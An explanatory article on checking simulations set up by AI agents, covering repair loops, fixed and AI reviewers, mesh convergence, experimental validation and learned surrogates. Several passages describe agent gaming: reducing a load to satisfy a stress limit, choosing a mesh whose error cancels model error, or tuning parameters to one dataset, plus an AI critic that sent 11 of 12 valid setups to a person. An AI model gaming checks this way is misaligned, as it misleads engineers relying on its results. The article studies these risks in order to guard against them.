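Automatic checks usually feed a repair loop, which can introduce new errors. At one point, Taverniers and colleagues let the language model rewrite a whole input file to remove warnings about events, the entries that schedule the solver's work. The rewrite also removed the event that drove the solver, and GEOS exited without calculating a single time step. A check for completed execution would catch this error, but not a repair that removes one load or support and leaves a model that still runs.

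The system therefore restricts repairs to existing input files:

- The language model has to name the exact attribute or element that it wants to change, and it may delete an element only if nothing else in the file refers to it.
- Fixed code makes the change on a copy, then checks the format, the physical limits and whether all required content is still there. If the edit fails, the current file stays as it was.
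- The system doesn't repeat an edit that has already failed to cure the same error. After a set number of attempts, it passes the problem to a person.

Taverniers and colleagues tested this on two valid files and three broken ones. Two of the broken files had a faulty reference to another part of the file, and the third lacked a table whose values were in the request. The language model was given the request, the file and the error log, but not the right answer. It corrected each broken file with one edit and left the valid files unchanged. In the most complex case, the repaired simulation reproduced the original pressures, stresses and displacements in all 495 comparisons.

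These were easy cases. Taverniers and colleagues chose defects that matched repairs the system could already make, and each defect stopped the solver, so the test doesn't show that the method can repair a silent error. The rules are also looser when the language model wrote the file. It may then change values as well as structure, as long as it keeps the main parts, so every fidelity check has to run again after a repair.

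For the bracket, the company could let an agent change the mesh and solver settings on its own, but not the loads, material, supports, geometry or stress limit. Otherwise, the agent's quickest way to bring a stress of 75 MPa within the limit would be to reduce the load.

### Three layers of checks for beams and frames

The structural design system by Luo and colleagues checks the solver, the model and the design separately. The solver check uses the ten standard cases already described. Results must be within 1% of an exact solution, or within 2% to 3% of an independent Ansys model, and any change to the solver code must pass all ten cases before it is used.

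Before each analysis, the program checks that the model has nodes, at least one fixed direction of movement and correctly applied loads. Requiring only one fixed direction is a very weak check, because a flat structure needs at least three to stay in place. Most of the protection comes from a drawing that shows the user the type of structure, its dimensions, the supports and the loads. The solver starts only after the user confirms them. This step is meant to catch errors such as an agent mistaking one span for the total length. But in the main experiments a script gave the default answers, so the results don't show how often a real user would notice such errors.

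The last layer compares the finished design with limits from building codes, such as a maximum deflection of 1/250 of the span for a simply supported beam. The program returns every violation and its size to the agent, which gets up to ten attempts to correct the design. The instructions restrict the direction of the correction. For example, if a beam bends too much, the agent may make it deeper or choose a stronger grade of material, but may not make it smaller.

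Feedback from this layer raised compliance from 57% to 99%. Without it, giving the language model tools or dividing the work among five agents made no difference. About six of the 440 runs still failed, all because of the frame's layout, and the system marked them as failed and listed the remaining violations, as a design tool should. However, the same program guided the corrections and counted the successes, so 99% is the rate at which designs satisfied that program. If an agent had entered half the requested load, the loop would have designed a beam for that smaller load and counted it as compliant.

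### A vision-language model as reviewer

Some errors, such as a missing obstacle or a flow that separates in the wrong place, are easy to see in a picture but hard to describe in a rule. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to review OpenFOAM simulations. A script draws the flow field, and the model compares the picture with the request. It can then accept the case or trigger a revision or a new run.

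In one study, the system simulated flow over a step with four turbulence models to find which best predicts where the flow reattaches behind the step. All four reattachment lengths came out negative, and three were identical. The reviewer flagged the extraction script, and the system declined to rank the models. Two general research agents with no such reviewer published rankings for the same task without comparing them with measurements.

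Somasekharan and colleagues then tested the reviewer on 16 planted failures. They copied four finished cases that had already passed and damaged each copy in one of four ways, without running any new simulations.

| Planted failure | How they planted it | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Missing output | Deleted result files or the last saved time steps | 4 of 4 |
| Wrong magnitude | Changed the request to demand a value the flow can't reach | 4 of 4 |
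| Broken post-processing | Overwrote results with zeros | 4 of 4 |
| Unfinished run | Kept only the early part, such as the first 500 of 5,000 time units | 2 of 4 |

The two cases that the visual review missed were shortened runs of the jet and the channel. Their planned end times had also changed to match, so the pictures looked complete. Somasekharan and colleagues propose running a fixed check before the visual review to confirm that the solver's errors and the quantity of interest have stopped changing.

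The reviewer also flagged all four undamaged copies. Somasekharan and colleagues explain that the request for these copies mentioned outputs the test didn't draw, such as a frequency spectrum, and they expect fewer false alarms in normal use. They may be right, but catching 14 of the 16 failures means little here, because the reviewer flagged 18 of the 20 cases and a program that rejected everything would have caught all 16 failures.

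As expected, solver checks missed the 16 planted failures, which were planted after the solver had finished. None was a wrong material, mesh or boundary condition. In the system's ordinary use, the reviewer caught 7 of 21 failures in runs that had already passed the solver-level review.

### Fixed rules against AI reviewers

A fixed rule always catches the error it was written to catch, takes almost no computation, and lets an engineer check why it flagged a problem. But someone has to think of the error first, and Taverniers and colleagues thought of the injection schedule error only after the system had made it. An AI reviewer can find contradictions that no rule covers, but so far it also raises many false alarms.

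An AI critic can catch errors that fixed checks miss, but it can also fail to approve valid setups. Taverniers and colleagues tested a critic that they built but left out of their main system. They gave it 12 valid setups and 12 copies, each of which contradicted one explicit requirement that the fixed checks didn't cover. The critic found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one valid setup and sent the other 11 to a person. Before the test, Taverniers and colleagues had required it to approve at least 11. Its corrections were also unreliable. Only seven of 12 passed the checks, and one of those seven also changed an unrelated output setting.

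Suppose a company runs 2,000 analyses a year and 12% are wrong, the rate for finished models in the factory study by Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira. If the critic performed as it did in its test, it would flag all 240 wrong analyses and about 1,610 of the 1,760 valid ones. Engineers would have to review more than 90% of the analyses and would probably soon stop taking the warnings seriously. The eight fixed checks in the factory study would raise only about 180 false alarms, but they would miss nearly half of the errors. The critic's test included 12 valid setups, so its true approval rate for valid work could be anywhere from 2% to 35%. Even at 35%, it would flag most valid analyses.

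The price of the AI calls hardly matters. The visual review took about 77 seconds per case, and the whole test cost less than a dollar. The main burden is the time engineers spend reading false alarms and writing and maintaining fixed rules.

Both kinds of check can repeat the error they are meant to catch. If a language model extracts the wrong injection rate from the request, and both the setup and the fidelity check use that number, the check won't catch the error. An AI reviewer can also misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the agent, as both AI models did with the doubled demand in the factory study. The Stanford study used the same model to write and critique the setup, and *AI CFD Scientist* used the same model for its agents and reviewer, so neither study shows whether a different model would be a better reviewer.

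For now, fixed checks should determine whether a run can go forward. An AI reviewer should only point out places for an engineer to look, and should not be able to approve a run or edit a setup. When it finds the same real error twice, someone should add a fixed check for that error.

### A check list for the bracket

The expected values for the bracket come from the request and a page of hand calculation. Before the agent starts, an engineer writes them into a file that the agent can't change. These values assume a rigid flange and count only the box and the 80 mm plate, so the flange's mass is additional.

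| Check | Expected value | An error that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Units | In millimetres, newtons and seconds, the box's mass is 0.002 tonnes | The agent enters 2, and the box weighs two tonnes |
| Mass | 2 kg for the box and 43 g for the plate | The box is missing, or the plate has the density of steel (126 g) |
| Support conditions | Only the flange's mounting face is fixed, and it doesn't move | A support on the wrong face |
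| Total reaction force, steady 3 g | 60 N | A missing or doubled load |
| Total reaction force, 3 g at 25 Hz | 85 N | A steady load in place of the vibration (60 N), or the stiffness of steel (67 N) |
| Load direction | The reaction acts across the thickness of the plate, with almost nothing in the other two directions | Shaking along the width, which would cut the bending stress at the root from 40 MPa to under 4 |
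| Natural frequency | 46 Hz | The stiffness of steel (79 Hz) |
| Hand-calculated stress | 40 MPa in bending at the root, 20 MPa halfway along the plate | A wrong thickness or length |
| Reported stress | The highest value at the fillet, recalculated from the saved results | The stress in the middle of the plate, reported as the peak |

The program should stop if the mass or a reaction force is off by more than about 2%, since both follow directly from the request. The hand-calculated stress needs a wider tolerance, perhaps 5%, because the formula simplifies the shape. The program should compare stresses halfway along the plate, where the fillet has no effect, and then confirm that the peak at the fillet is about 1.5 times the bending stress at the root.

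Checking the stress alone is not enough to identify the unit error. The error gives the box a mass of two tonnes, which lowers the bracket's natural frequency to about 1.5 Hz. At 25 Hz, the box then hardly moves, and the calculated stress at the fillet is about 145 MPa. That is too high, but it looks like the result of a weak design, so an agent with permission to change the design would make the plate thicker. The mass check finds the error before the solver starts.

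The expected values assume a rigid flange, so the list also needs an entry for the joint's stiffness. This entry has no expected value, but it must name a source for the stiffness, such as a measurement or a test on the same joint. If the request doesn't give a source, the program stops and asks the engineer for one.

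## Verify the numerics and validate against experiment

A setup can pass every automatic check and still give a wrong number because the mesh is too coarse or the equations leave out something that matters in the real part. *Verification and Validation*, from the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, divides verification into code verification, which tests the software, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular result.

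### Code verification against exact solutions

An engineer verifies a code by solving a problem with a known answer on several meshes. The error should shrink at the rate theory predicts as the mesh gets finer. With a second-order method, halving the element size divides the error by four. Checking the rate is stricter than checking that the error is small, because a bug can leave a small error that refining the mesh doesn't remove.

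The solver behind *PDE-Agents* passed this test on two problems, with observed orders of 2.04 and 2.00 on meshes from 8 to 128 elements along each side. The exact solution to a third problem was a straight line, which these elements reproduce perfectly on any mesh. The error of about 10⁻⁹ on that problem suggests the basic coding is correct, but it can't be used to measure the order.

Most industrial problems have no exact solution to check a solver against, so engineers use the method of manufactured solutions, in which they choose an answer and then calculate the source that would produce it. For example, steady heat flow along a bar obeys −k d²T/dx² = q, where k is the conductivity, T the temperature and q the heat added per unit volume. For the answer T = sin(πx), the source has to be q = kπ² sin(πx). The engineer gives the solver this source and compares the computed temperature with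 the sine curve. The Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008) required this test for every code option that mattered to its validation case.

An agent that writes its own solver code needs a new test of this kind for each new piece. Somasekharan and colleagues had their system AI CFD Scientist program a new viscosity law for flow in a channel,

ν = ν∞ + k γ̇ⁿ⁻¹,

where γ̇ is the shear rate and the other symbols are constants. The system compared one case with an exact solution and got a centreline speed of 1.4925 m/s instead of 1.5. That case had n = 1, which makes the shear rate drop out of the formula, so the comparison could not reveal a mistake in the part that was new. With ν∞ set to zero, the law has an exact channel solution for other values of n, and comparing with that would have been a real test.

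### Estimating mesh error with three meshes

Once the code is sound, the engineer still has to know how far one particular result is from the solution of its equations. On a fine enough mesh with cell size h, a computed quantity f behaves like

f = f₀ + C hᵖ,

where f₀ is the value without mesh error, p is the order and C is a constant. The formula has three unknowns, so it takes three meshes.

Suppose a flow solver gives a drag coefficient of 0.3200 on a coarse mesh, 0.3040 on a medium one and 0.3000 on a fine one. Each refinement halves the cell size, so the refinement ratio r is 2.

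1. The first refinement changes the drag by 0.0160 and the second by 0.0040.
2. The observed order is p = ln(0.0160 / 0.0040) / ln 2 = 2, as a second-order solver should give.
3. The extrapolated value is f₀ = 0.3000 − 0.0040 / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.2987.
4. The grid convergence index (GCI) on the fine mesh is 1.25 × (0.0040 / 0.3000) / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.56%, or about ±0.0017.
5. The same index for the coarser pair of meshes is 2.19%. It should be about rᵖ = 4 times the fine one, and it is 3.9 times.

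Patrick Roache proposed the index in *Perspective*, a 1994 article, so that engineers could report mesh studies with different refinement ratios on a common scale. The 1.25 is a safety factor based on experience. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* recommends a factor of 3 for studies with only two meshes, which are too few to determine the order of convergence.

The calculation assumes that the solver has finished iterating on each mesh. Under the procedure published with the Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy*, the iteration error should be at least ten times smaller than the mesh error. In this example, the agent should therefore not stop a run until the drag has settled to within about 0.0001. The procedure also recommends a refinement ratio above 1.3. In three dimensions, a ratio of 1.3 multiplies the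 number of cells by 2.2 and a ratio of 2 multiplies it by eight, so engineers and agents have an incentive to use small ratios, which require less computation.

### When the method fails

Real results often don't follow the formula. In each row below, the fine mesh gives nearly the same drag as before, but the pattern of results is unusable or suspicious. The last column applies rules from the *Summary of Uncertainty Procedure* (2018) used by NASA's turbulence-modelling website, TMR.

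| Drag on the coarse, medium and fine mesh | Problem | Error estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3200, 0.3010, 0.3000 | Observed order of 4.2, too good for a second-order solver | The plain index gives 0.02%, and the site's rule widens it to 8.3% |
| 0.3080, 0.3040, 0.3005 | Observed order of 0.2, so the result has barely begun to converge | The plain index gives 10%, and the site's rule caps it at 3.1% |
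| 0.3000, 0.3040, 0.3010 | The drag goes up and then down | None, although one published rule would give 4% |
| 0.3100, 0.3060, 0.3000 | The changes grow as the mesh gets finer | None |

The case in the first row is the most dangerous, because a program that calculates only the index would report an excellent result. *Successive Procedure for Solution Verification Based on User Needs* (Weinmeister and Sanjaya, 2024) shows that a small change in one mesh's result can cause this. In its invented example, three meshes give a pressure drop of 10, 12 and 13.2 kPa across a valve. Changing the middle value from 12 to 12.2 kPa raises the observed order from 1.95 to 3 and reduces the error estimate for the coarsest mesh from 6.25 to 5.04 kPa. The paper's procedure adds meshes one at a time until the observed order is believable, and with five meshes the estimate is 6.85 kPa.

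If the results show a bad convergence pattern, the analyst should run another mesh or state that the error is unknown. *SIREN* (2026), on a solver for the wave resistance of ships, marks such cases in its results table as "not monotonic" or "low p" and gives no extrapolated value for the "low p" cases. A failed extrapolation can also point to a hidden mistake by the user, according to *Calculation of Numerical Uncertainty*, which examined commercial flow codes. In stress analysis, one such mistake is asking for the peak stress at a perfectly sharp corner.

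A mesh convergence study can look clean even when the model is set up wrong. *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (2026) tested this on a model of a medical electrode with a true impedance of 93.950 ohms. Swapping two conductivities gave 136.806 ohms, and leaving out a factor for the round geometry gave 0.393 ohms. Both wrong models converged smoothly, with narrow error bands around those values. A mesh study therefore belongs after the fidelity checks and can't replace them.

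### The automatic mesh check in AI CFD Scientist

Few agents check the mesh, and the two general research agents that Somasekharan and colleagues compared with AI CFD Scientist did not. AI CFD Scientist runs each case on a baseline mesh and on a refined one, with about 10% more refinement near walls and 5% elsewhere. If a quantity changes by more than 5% between the two meshes, the system calls for a full convergence study. Otherwise it keeps the baseline mesh.

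These refinements correspond to ratios of about 1.05 to 1.10, well below the recommended 1.3. The NPARC Alliance sets 1.1 as the minimum for telling mesh error from other numerical errors, and warns that a ratio close to 1 makes the change between meshes artificially small. From the formula for f, the error on the baseline mesh is roughly

error ≈ change × rᵖ / (rᵖ − 1).

A result that changes by exactly 5% just passes the check. The table shows how large its error could be.

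| Refinement ratio | Baseline error, second-order convergence | Baseline error, first-order convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 54% | 105% |
| 1.10 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.3 | 12% | 22% |
| 2 | 7% | 10% |

The coarse mesh in the drag example would pass easily, because refining it by a ratio of 1.05 to 1.10 would change the drag by only 0.6% to 1.2%. Yet its drag of 0.3200 is 7% above the extrapolated value.

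A paper on flow over a hill, written by AI CFD Scientist, applies this check to three meshes. The point counts give refinement ratios of about 1.09 and 1.07. The average wall friction rose by 1.01% at the first refinement and fell by 0.46% at the second, so it has no observed order of convergence. The peak wall shear changed most, by 2.47%. If it converges at second order, its error on the baseline mesh is about 19%. The paper concludes that the baseline mesh is sufficient, which may be true, but refinements this small can't establish it.

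A larger refinement ratio helps, but comparing only two meshes can still give a misleading result. In *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026), a flow study of a porous catalyst, halving the cell size changed one result by about 3%, which would have passed a 5% threshold. Halving it again changed the result by about 12%, and the study treats its extrapolated value as qualitative.

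An agent can also pass by accident if the refined mesh never reaches the solver, because the results are then identical. In the hill study, two other runs similarly reproduced an earlier one bit for bit because their new settings had not taken effect. The program should read the number of cells from each solver log and reject a mesh study in which that number didn't change as planned.

The threshold for the change in a result between meshes should depend on the accuracy the decision needs. To keep the baseline mesh's error below 2% with second-order convergence, the result can change by at most 1.5% for a refinement ratio of 2, 0.8% for 1.3 and 0.35% for 1.1. A change of 0.35% might be no larger than the iteration error. A sensible rule for an agent is to use three meshes with a ratio of at least 1.3 for the first design of each kind and for the final design, and two meshes for the variants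 in between. Weinmeister and Sanjaya are stricter and want a new mesh study after any change of parameters or mesh, which few companies will do for hundreds of variants.

### Comparing simulation with measurement

Validation in VVUQ 20, ASME's standard for flow and heat transfer, starts with a subtraction. If S is the simulated value and D the measured one, the comparison error is

E = S − D.

Neither value is exact, so the standard combines three uncertainties into a validation uncertainty:

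U_val = √(U_num² + U_input² + U_D²).

U_num is the numerical uncertainty, which can be estimated with the GCI. U_input is the uncertainty from inputs that aren't known exactly, such as the air speed, and U_D is the uncertainty from the measurement. The formula assumes that the three are independent. The error of the physical model then lies between E − U_val and E + U_val, with about 95% confidence if the three uncertainties are also given at that confidence level.

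Suppose a wind-tunnel test gives a drag coefficient of 0.312 for the body with the simulated drag of 0.300. The mesh study gives U_num = 0.0017. Varying the air speed and turbulence within their tolerances gives U_input = 0.003, and the wind tunnel's operators state U_D = 0.004. Then

E = 0.300 − 0.312 = −0.012 and U_val = √(0.0017² + 0.003² + 0.004²) ≈ 0.0053.

The model error lies between about −0.017 and −0.007, so the model understates the drag by 2% to 6%. Neither the mesh nor the scatter in the test can explain this gap. Plausible causes include the turbulence model and anything the simulation left out, such as the strut that held the body in the tunnel.

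If the measurement uncertainty were 0.012 instead of 0.004, U_val would rise to 0.0125 and the interval would run from −0.0245 to +0.0005, which includes zero even though the simulation is no better. If a company accepts any model whose error is smaller than U_val, less precise measurements make a model easier to accept.

*On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that the procedure estimates model error and isn't a pass/fail test. The acceptance limit has to come from the design decision. For example, if drag must not exceed 0.310 and a similar body has a simulated drag of 0.302, the same model error would put its real drag between about 0.309 and 0.319, so the body probably exceeds the limit.

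Engineers often skip the input uncertainty, U_input, because estimating it takes extra runs. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, applied VVUQ 20 to an aerofoil but left out U_input for lack of time, while warning that it could be significant. At most points, they found a model error clearly larger than the uncertainty. Because they omitted U_input, they can't rule out that some of that error comes from the inputs. The omission is riskier with an agent, because the agent may have guessed some inputs.

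### Agreement by cancellation and by tuning

The comparison error is itself a sum of errors with signs:

E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D.

In the drag example, the model error is about −0.013 once the mesh error is removed. A coarser mesh raises the predicted drag, so with cells 3.2 times as large as those of the fine mesh, the mesh error would be +0.013. The two errors would cancel, and the simulation would match the measured 0.312 exactly. An agent allowed to choose the mesh that best fits the test would choose this one, but its next prediction would be wrong as soon as a new shape changed either error. Under the Journal of Fluids Engineering's policy, "reasonable agreement" with experiment can't justify a result from a single mesh, especially if the model has adjustable parameters. The engineer should therefore choose the mesh before anyone looks at the test data.

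Tuning can produce the same false agreement. Suppose a hammer test shows that the aluminium bracket vibrates at 42 Hz instead of the calculated 46. An agent can match 42 Hz by making the bolted joint more flexible, or by keeping the joint rigid and raising the mass of the box from 2 to 2.4 kg. At 3 g and 25 Hz, the first model gives a stress of 66 MPa, below the allowable 70, and the second gives 79. The frequency can't distinguish between them, because the agent tuned both models to match it. Weighing the box would show which is right, and so would a strain measurement the agent has not seen.

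In a real example of heavy tuning, Somasekharan and colleagues asked AI CFD Scientist to improve a turbulence model for the flow over a hill. It made 44 attempts to match the wall friction from one highly detailed simulation, which stood in for measurements. The best attempt reduced the friction error by 7.89% by increasing or reducing turbulence in four patches at fixed positions along this hill, using 16 adjustable numbers. The error score did not include the point where the flow reattaches, which the original model put at 7.8 hill heights instead of 4.7. They call the result a candidate model and have not tested it on another shape, so the 7.89% measures only the improvement in fit to one data set.

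An agent makes this problem worse because it can try dozens of adjustments overnight. The company should split its test data before the work starts, let the agent see only the part meant for tuning, and record how many versions the agent tries.

### A new model for every design

Companies traditionally validate models that they keep. VVUQ 50.1, ASME's *Guide to a Model Life Cycle Approach* (2026), ties validation to the stages of a model's life, and NASA's handbook places validation against measurements in the phase before the model goes into use. But an agent may write a new model for every bracket and use each one only once. By the time anyone could validate such a model, the company would already have tested the bracket.

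The company can respond by validating a fixed template, by validating the procedure that produces the models, or by testing every final design.

| | Fixed template | Modelling procedure | Test of each final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Fill in dimensions, loads and materials | Write each model under written rules | Anything |
| What the company tests | Parts that span the template's range | A random sample of parts from the family | Every design it intends to release |
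| Main cost | One test programme, and an engineer to maintain the template | A larger test programme, and agent runs on every case | A prototype and a test for each design |
| Main weakness | An error in the template affects every part | Good average results can hide an occasional bad model | The result comes late and covers only the tested loads |

Validating a fixed template is closest to ordinary validation, since only the inputs vary. The evidence applies to the next bracket if its joint, shape and load are of the same kind. The agent contributes less but can make fewer kinds of mistakes. The company still has to guard against the agent forcing an unsuitable part, such as a bracket with two arms, into the template.

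Validating a procedure means treating the agent, its instructions, the solver and the checks as one method. Suppose the company has strain measurements for ten brackets from one family. The agent models each from the original request, without seeing the measurements, and the ratio of measured to simulated stress averages 1.00 with a standard deviation of 5%. If the ratios follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for one new bracket is

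1.00 ± 2.26 × 0.05 × √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 1.00 ± 0.12,

where 2.26 is the statistical factor for ten cases. A simulated stress of 60 MPa then means a real one between 53 and 67 MPa, just inside the allowable 70.

The weak point is the assumption of a normal distribution, because a silent error such as a missing load lies far outside it. If 12% of finished models contain such an error, as in the factory study, there is a 28% chance that ten cases include none, and the calculated range would then not account for these errors. Validating the procedure measures the ordinary scatter between good models, so the acceptance checks still have to catch the bad ones in every run.

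The agent should also model each bracket several times, because its modelling choices may vary between runs. Kirsch and colleagues added a fourth term to the formula for U_val to cover the variation between repeated trainings of their learned model, and an engineer could add a similar term for variation between the agent's runs. Testing more brackets doesn't average out errors that the tests share, such as those from a badly calibrated strain gauge, so these errors need separate treatment. ASME's *Multivariate Metric for Validation*, a supplement to VVUQ 20, accounts for such shared uncertainties when it combines many comparisons into one figure.

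When the vendor releases a new language model, the company can reuse the measurements to check the updated agent on the same ten brackets, without repeating the tests. But as with the qualification suite, each reuse tunes the agent somewhat to those brackets.

Testing the final design gives the most direct evidence, regardless of who wrote the simulation setup. It also corrects for the optimiser's tendency to pick designs whose performance the model overestimates. But testing one sample doesn't measure variation between parts, and a failure at this stage can delay the product. If every test costs the same, a programme that tests ten brackets recovers its cost after ten designs, provided that it lets the company skip the later tests of final designs.

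Good experiments are often scarce, so NAFEMS (2025) describes a spectrum of validation methods, from dedicated experiments down to expert review, and accepts weaker evidence for less critical uses. Under ASME's standards, however, only comparison with physical experiments counts as validation.

The methods also combine well. For the bracket, the best use of a small budget is to use a fixed template, measure strain on a few brackets, and then hammer-test the joint on each final design.

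### Use outside the validated range

The validation domain is the region of conditions that the test points span. According to NAFEMS's *validation domain*, when analysts use a model inside this region, they assume its error resembles the error at neighbouring test points. Outside it, the prediction is an extrapolation and needs a larger uncertainty estimate or new experiments.

Estimating the error between test points takes many runs, even for a simple shape. Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus (2025), in *Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors*, simulated an aerofoil at nine angles between −1° and 9°, using five meshes for each angle and more to account for a possible 0.2° error in the angle. They fitted a curve to the model error at six of the angles and used it to estimate the error at the other three, which were all inside the tested range. They then compared these estimates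 with the measured errors.

A curve like this can quickly become inaccurate beyond the last point because the physics may change. Kirsch and colleagues stopped at 10° for their aerofoil because at steeper angles the flow nearly separates from the surface and the lift no longer follows a simple trend. Some of their simulations near 15° didn't converge. An agent that repairs its own runs might get such a case to finish with a result that looks like any other.

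The limits also have to use the right variables. Suppose the company validates its template on brackets with natural frequencies of 40 Hz or more, and the agent then proposes the 4 mm plate, at 33 Hz. The plate is only 1 mm thinner, and its material, joint and load are familiar. But a 5% error in the natural frequency changes the stress by about 13% at 33 Hz, compared with about 4% at 46 Hz, because 33 Hz is closer to the machine's 25 Hz. A limit on the ratio of the bracket's natural frequency to the machine's frequency would exclude this plate, but a limit on thickness alone might not.

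A new combination of values can also put a design outside the tested range. If the tests covered only thin plates with light boxes and thick plates with heavy ones, a thin plate with a heavy box is outside the range even though its thickness and weight are each within the tested limits. A program can compare every new design with the tested points before the solver starts. If the design lies outside the range, the program should withhold the validated error estimate and send the case to an engineer, who can restrict the design, add a margin or order a test.

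## Decide when a learned surrogate may replace the solver

Evidence for a surrogate's prediction has to come from other designs that someone has run through the solver, because the engineer has no mesh to refine or solver log to read for the new design. That evidence is useful only if those designs resemble the new one.

### How the errors add up

To train a surrogate, engineers first run the solver on hundreds or thousands of designs. Let S(x) be the solver's result for design x and g(x) the surrogate's prediction. Training adjusts the surrogate's internal numbers, often millions of them, to make the sum of (g(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ))² over the training designs as small as possible. The real product appears nowhere in that sum. If R(x) is the real value, the surrogate's total error is

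g(x) − R(x) = [g(x) − S(x)] + [S(x) − R(x)].

Training can only reduce the surrogate's error relative to the solver, g(x) − S(x). The surrogate still inherits the solver's own error, such as the 22 MPa by which the solver underestimates the bracket's stress when every training run assumes a rigid flange.

Kirsch and colleagues measured both errors on the NACA 0012, a symmetrical aerofoil with published wind-tunnel data. They simulated it at angles from −10° to 10° and at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million (the Reynolds number measures speed and size relative to the air's viscosity). They then trained a small neural network to predict lift and drag from the angle and the Reynolds number. They repeated the training 100 times, each time using 90% of the data and testing the network on the rest.

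The network reproduced the simulated lift coefficient with a typical error of about 0.0006, well below the 0.004 by which repeated wind-tunnel measurements could differ. Compared with the wind-tunnel measurements, however, its lift and drag were off by up to 20% at most angles, and its lift by more near 0°, where lift is almost zero. These errors closely followed those of the simulations, so most of the error came from there. At some angles the network was closer to the measurements than the simulation was, but only because its own error happened to offset the simulation's.

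Kirsch and colleagues also tested the network at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where they had run no simulations, and found it about as accurate there as at the other three Reynolds numbers. They did not test it outside the range of the training data. A better network would have improved these predictions very little, so they suggest correcting for the known bias instead.

### An acceptance procedure

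ASME's VVUQ 70 subcommittee has no published standard to follow and DNV-RP-0665 covers machine learning in general, so a company has to write its own procedure for accepting a surrogate. A workable one has six steps:

1. Write down the permitted range of designs and conditions, and the quantity of interest.
2. Test the surrogate on whole design families that it has never seen.
3. Report the worst error and the effect on the decision, as well as the average error.
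4. Check the predictions against conservation laws and symmetries.
5. Attach an interval to each prediction, and add the solver's own error.
6. Rerun the solver on the designs that the surrogate selects and on some that it rejects.

Jakeman and colleagues make 16 recommendations, several of which support these steps. They ask developers to state the conditions under which they verified, calibrated and validated a model, and the conditions under which others will use it, because the data may differ between the two. They also ask developers to choose quantities of interest that suit the model's purpose, validate against independent data, and set a limit on the uncertainty of predictions. Even after a model passes validation, they would base its acceptance on its accuracy under the conditions of use.

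They also recommend training the surrogate several times with different random starting points and data samples. If a design's predicted drag changes by 3% between training runs, a single run can't support a decision that depends on a 1% difference in drag.

The permitted range needs to specify materials, joints and loading as well as dimensions. For the bracket, it could cover machined aluminium plates with one type of bolted joint, shaken at 25 Hz, with a natural frequency of at least 40 Hz. The joint's stiffness has to be either an input to the surrogate or fixed by the range. The company should also list the training simulations that failed. Jakeman and colleagues want developers to document how they handled missing runs, which can occur when the solver becomes unstable for certain inputs. Dropping those runs leaves a gap in the training data, but the surrogate will still return a number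 for a design in that gap.

### Tests on unseen families

Engineers often test a surrogate on a random tenth of the data. If the data contain 100 variations of one car, almost every test car closely resembles one in the training set, and the score measures how well the surrogate interpolates between similar designs. A company that wants to use the surrogate on next year's car needs to test it on a whole family of cars left out of the training set.

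*Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning* (Keum and Warey, 2026) describes a General Motors test of how well a surrogate predicts drag for vehicle families left out of its training. The data came from 511 flow simulations of five families of production-type vehicles: a small crossover, a mid-size SUV and three large SUVs. Keum and Warey trained a surrogate with 61 million parameters on four families and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each family. On new variations of the training families, the average drag error was below 8 N, or about 2% of the drag. On one of the large SUVs, when it was left out of training, the error was 75.9 N, nearly a fifth of the drag. Those predictions still correlated weakly with the true values, but Keum and Warey judged them unusable for design.

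Simple limits would not have excluded that SUV. The five families overlap in size, and each overlaps with at least one other in drag and frontal area. They differ in roof profile, underbody and rear end, which are harder to express as a permitted range.

Two studies on public data show how much the result depends on which family is missing from the training data. In *CarBench*, Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates on about 8,000 simulated cars and left out one body style at a time. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) took surrogates trained on variations of one saloon car and applied them to four other datasets. Both report the error in surface pressure relative to the size of the pressure itself, so a model that predicts zero everywhere scores 1.0. The figures below are for Transolver,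 a surrogate design that both studies tested.

| Study | Unseen designs | Error on familiar designs | Error on unseen designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elrefaie and colleagues | Notchbacks (saloons with a separate boot) | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Elrefaie and colleagues | Estate cars | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Elrefaie and colleagues | Fastbacks (cars with a sloping rear) | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Nerrise and colleagues | Four other datasets | 0.04 | 0.73 to 1.04 |

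The fastbacks were the largest group, so leaving them out also left the least training data, and the study can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar shape from the effect of less data. The datasets used by Nerrise and colleagues differ in solver, turbulence model and air speed as well as shape, so their results are a poor measure of the effect of shape alone. They do suggest that a surrogate bought pretrained may perform poorly on simulations set up differently from those it was trained on.

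A few new simulations can restore much of the accuracy a surrogate loses on an unseen vehicle family. Keum and Warey gave the surrogate 30 cases from the unseen SUV family, 20 for training and 10 for choosing the best version, and the average drag error fell from 75.9 to 9.2 N. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small corrections in every layer. Retraining all 61 million parameters on the same 20 cases worked much less well. Averaged over the five families, it explained 40% of the variation in pressure drag, compared with 85% for low-rank adaptation, and on the small crossover it did worse than predicting the average drag for every case.

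Adaptation can also make a surrogate less accurate on the data it was first trained on. When Nerrise and colleagues retrained Transolver on ten simulations from another dataset, its error on the original cars rose from 0.04 to 0.35. They reduced the error to about 0.10 by mixing in suitable simulations from the original set. A company should therefore repeat the whole acceptance test after adapting a surrogate, including the old families if it still plans to use the surrogate on them.

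### Errors that an average hides

*Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* (Zafar, 2026) makes the general point that accuracy averaged over a flow field does not establish reliability. Even after adaptation, the GM surrogate was off by 18.7 N on the baseline version of another large SUV, compared with 3.9 N when that family was in the training data. An engineer who saw only average errors would not expect an error that large on a family's baseline design.

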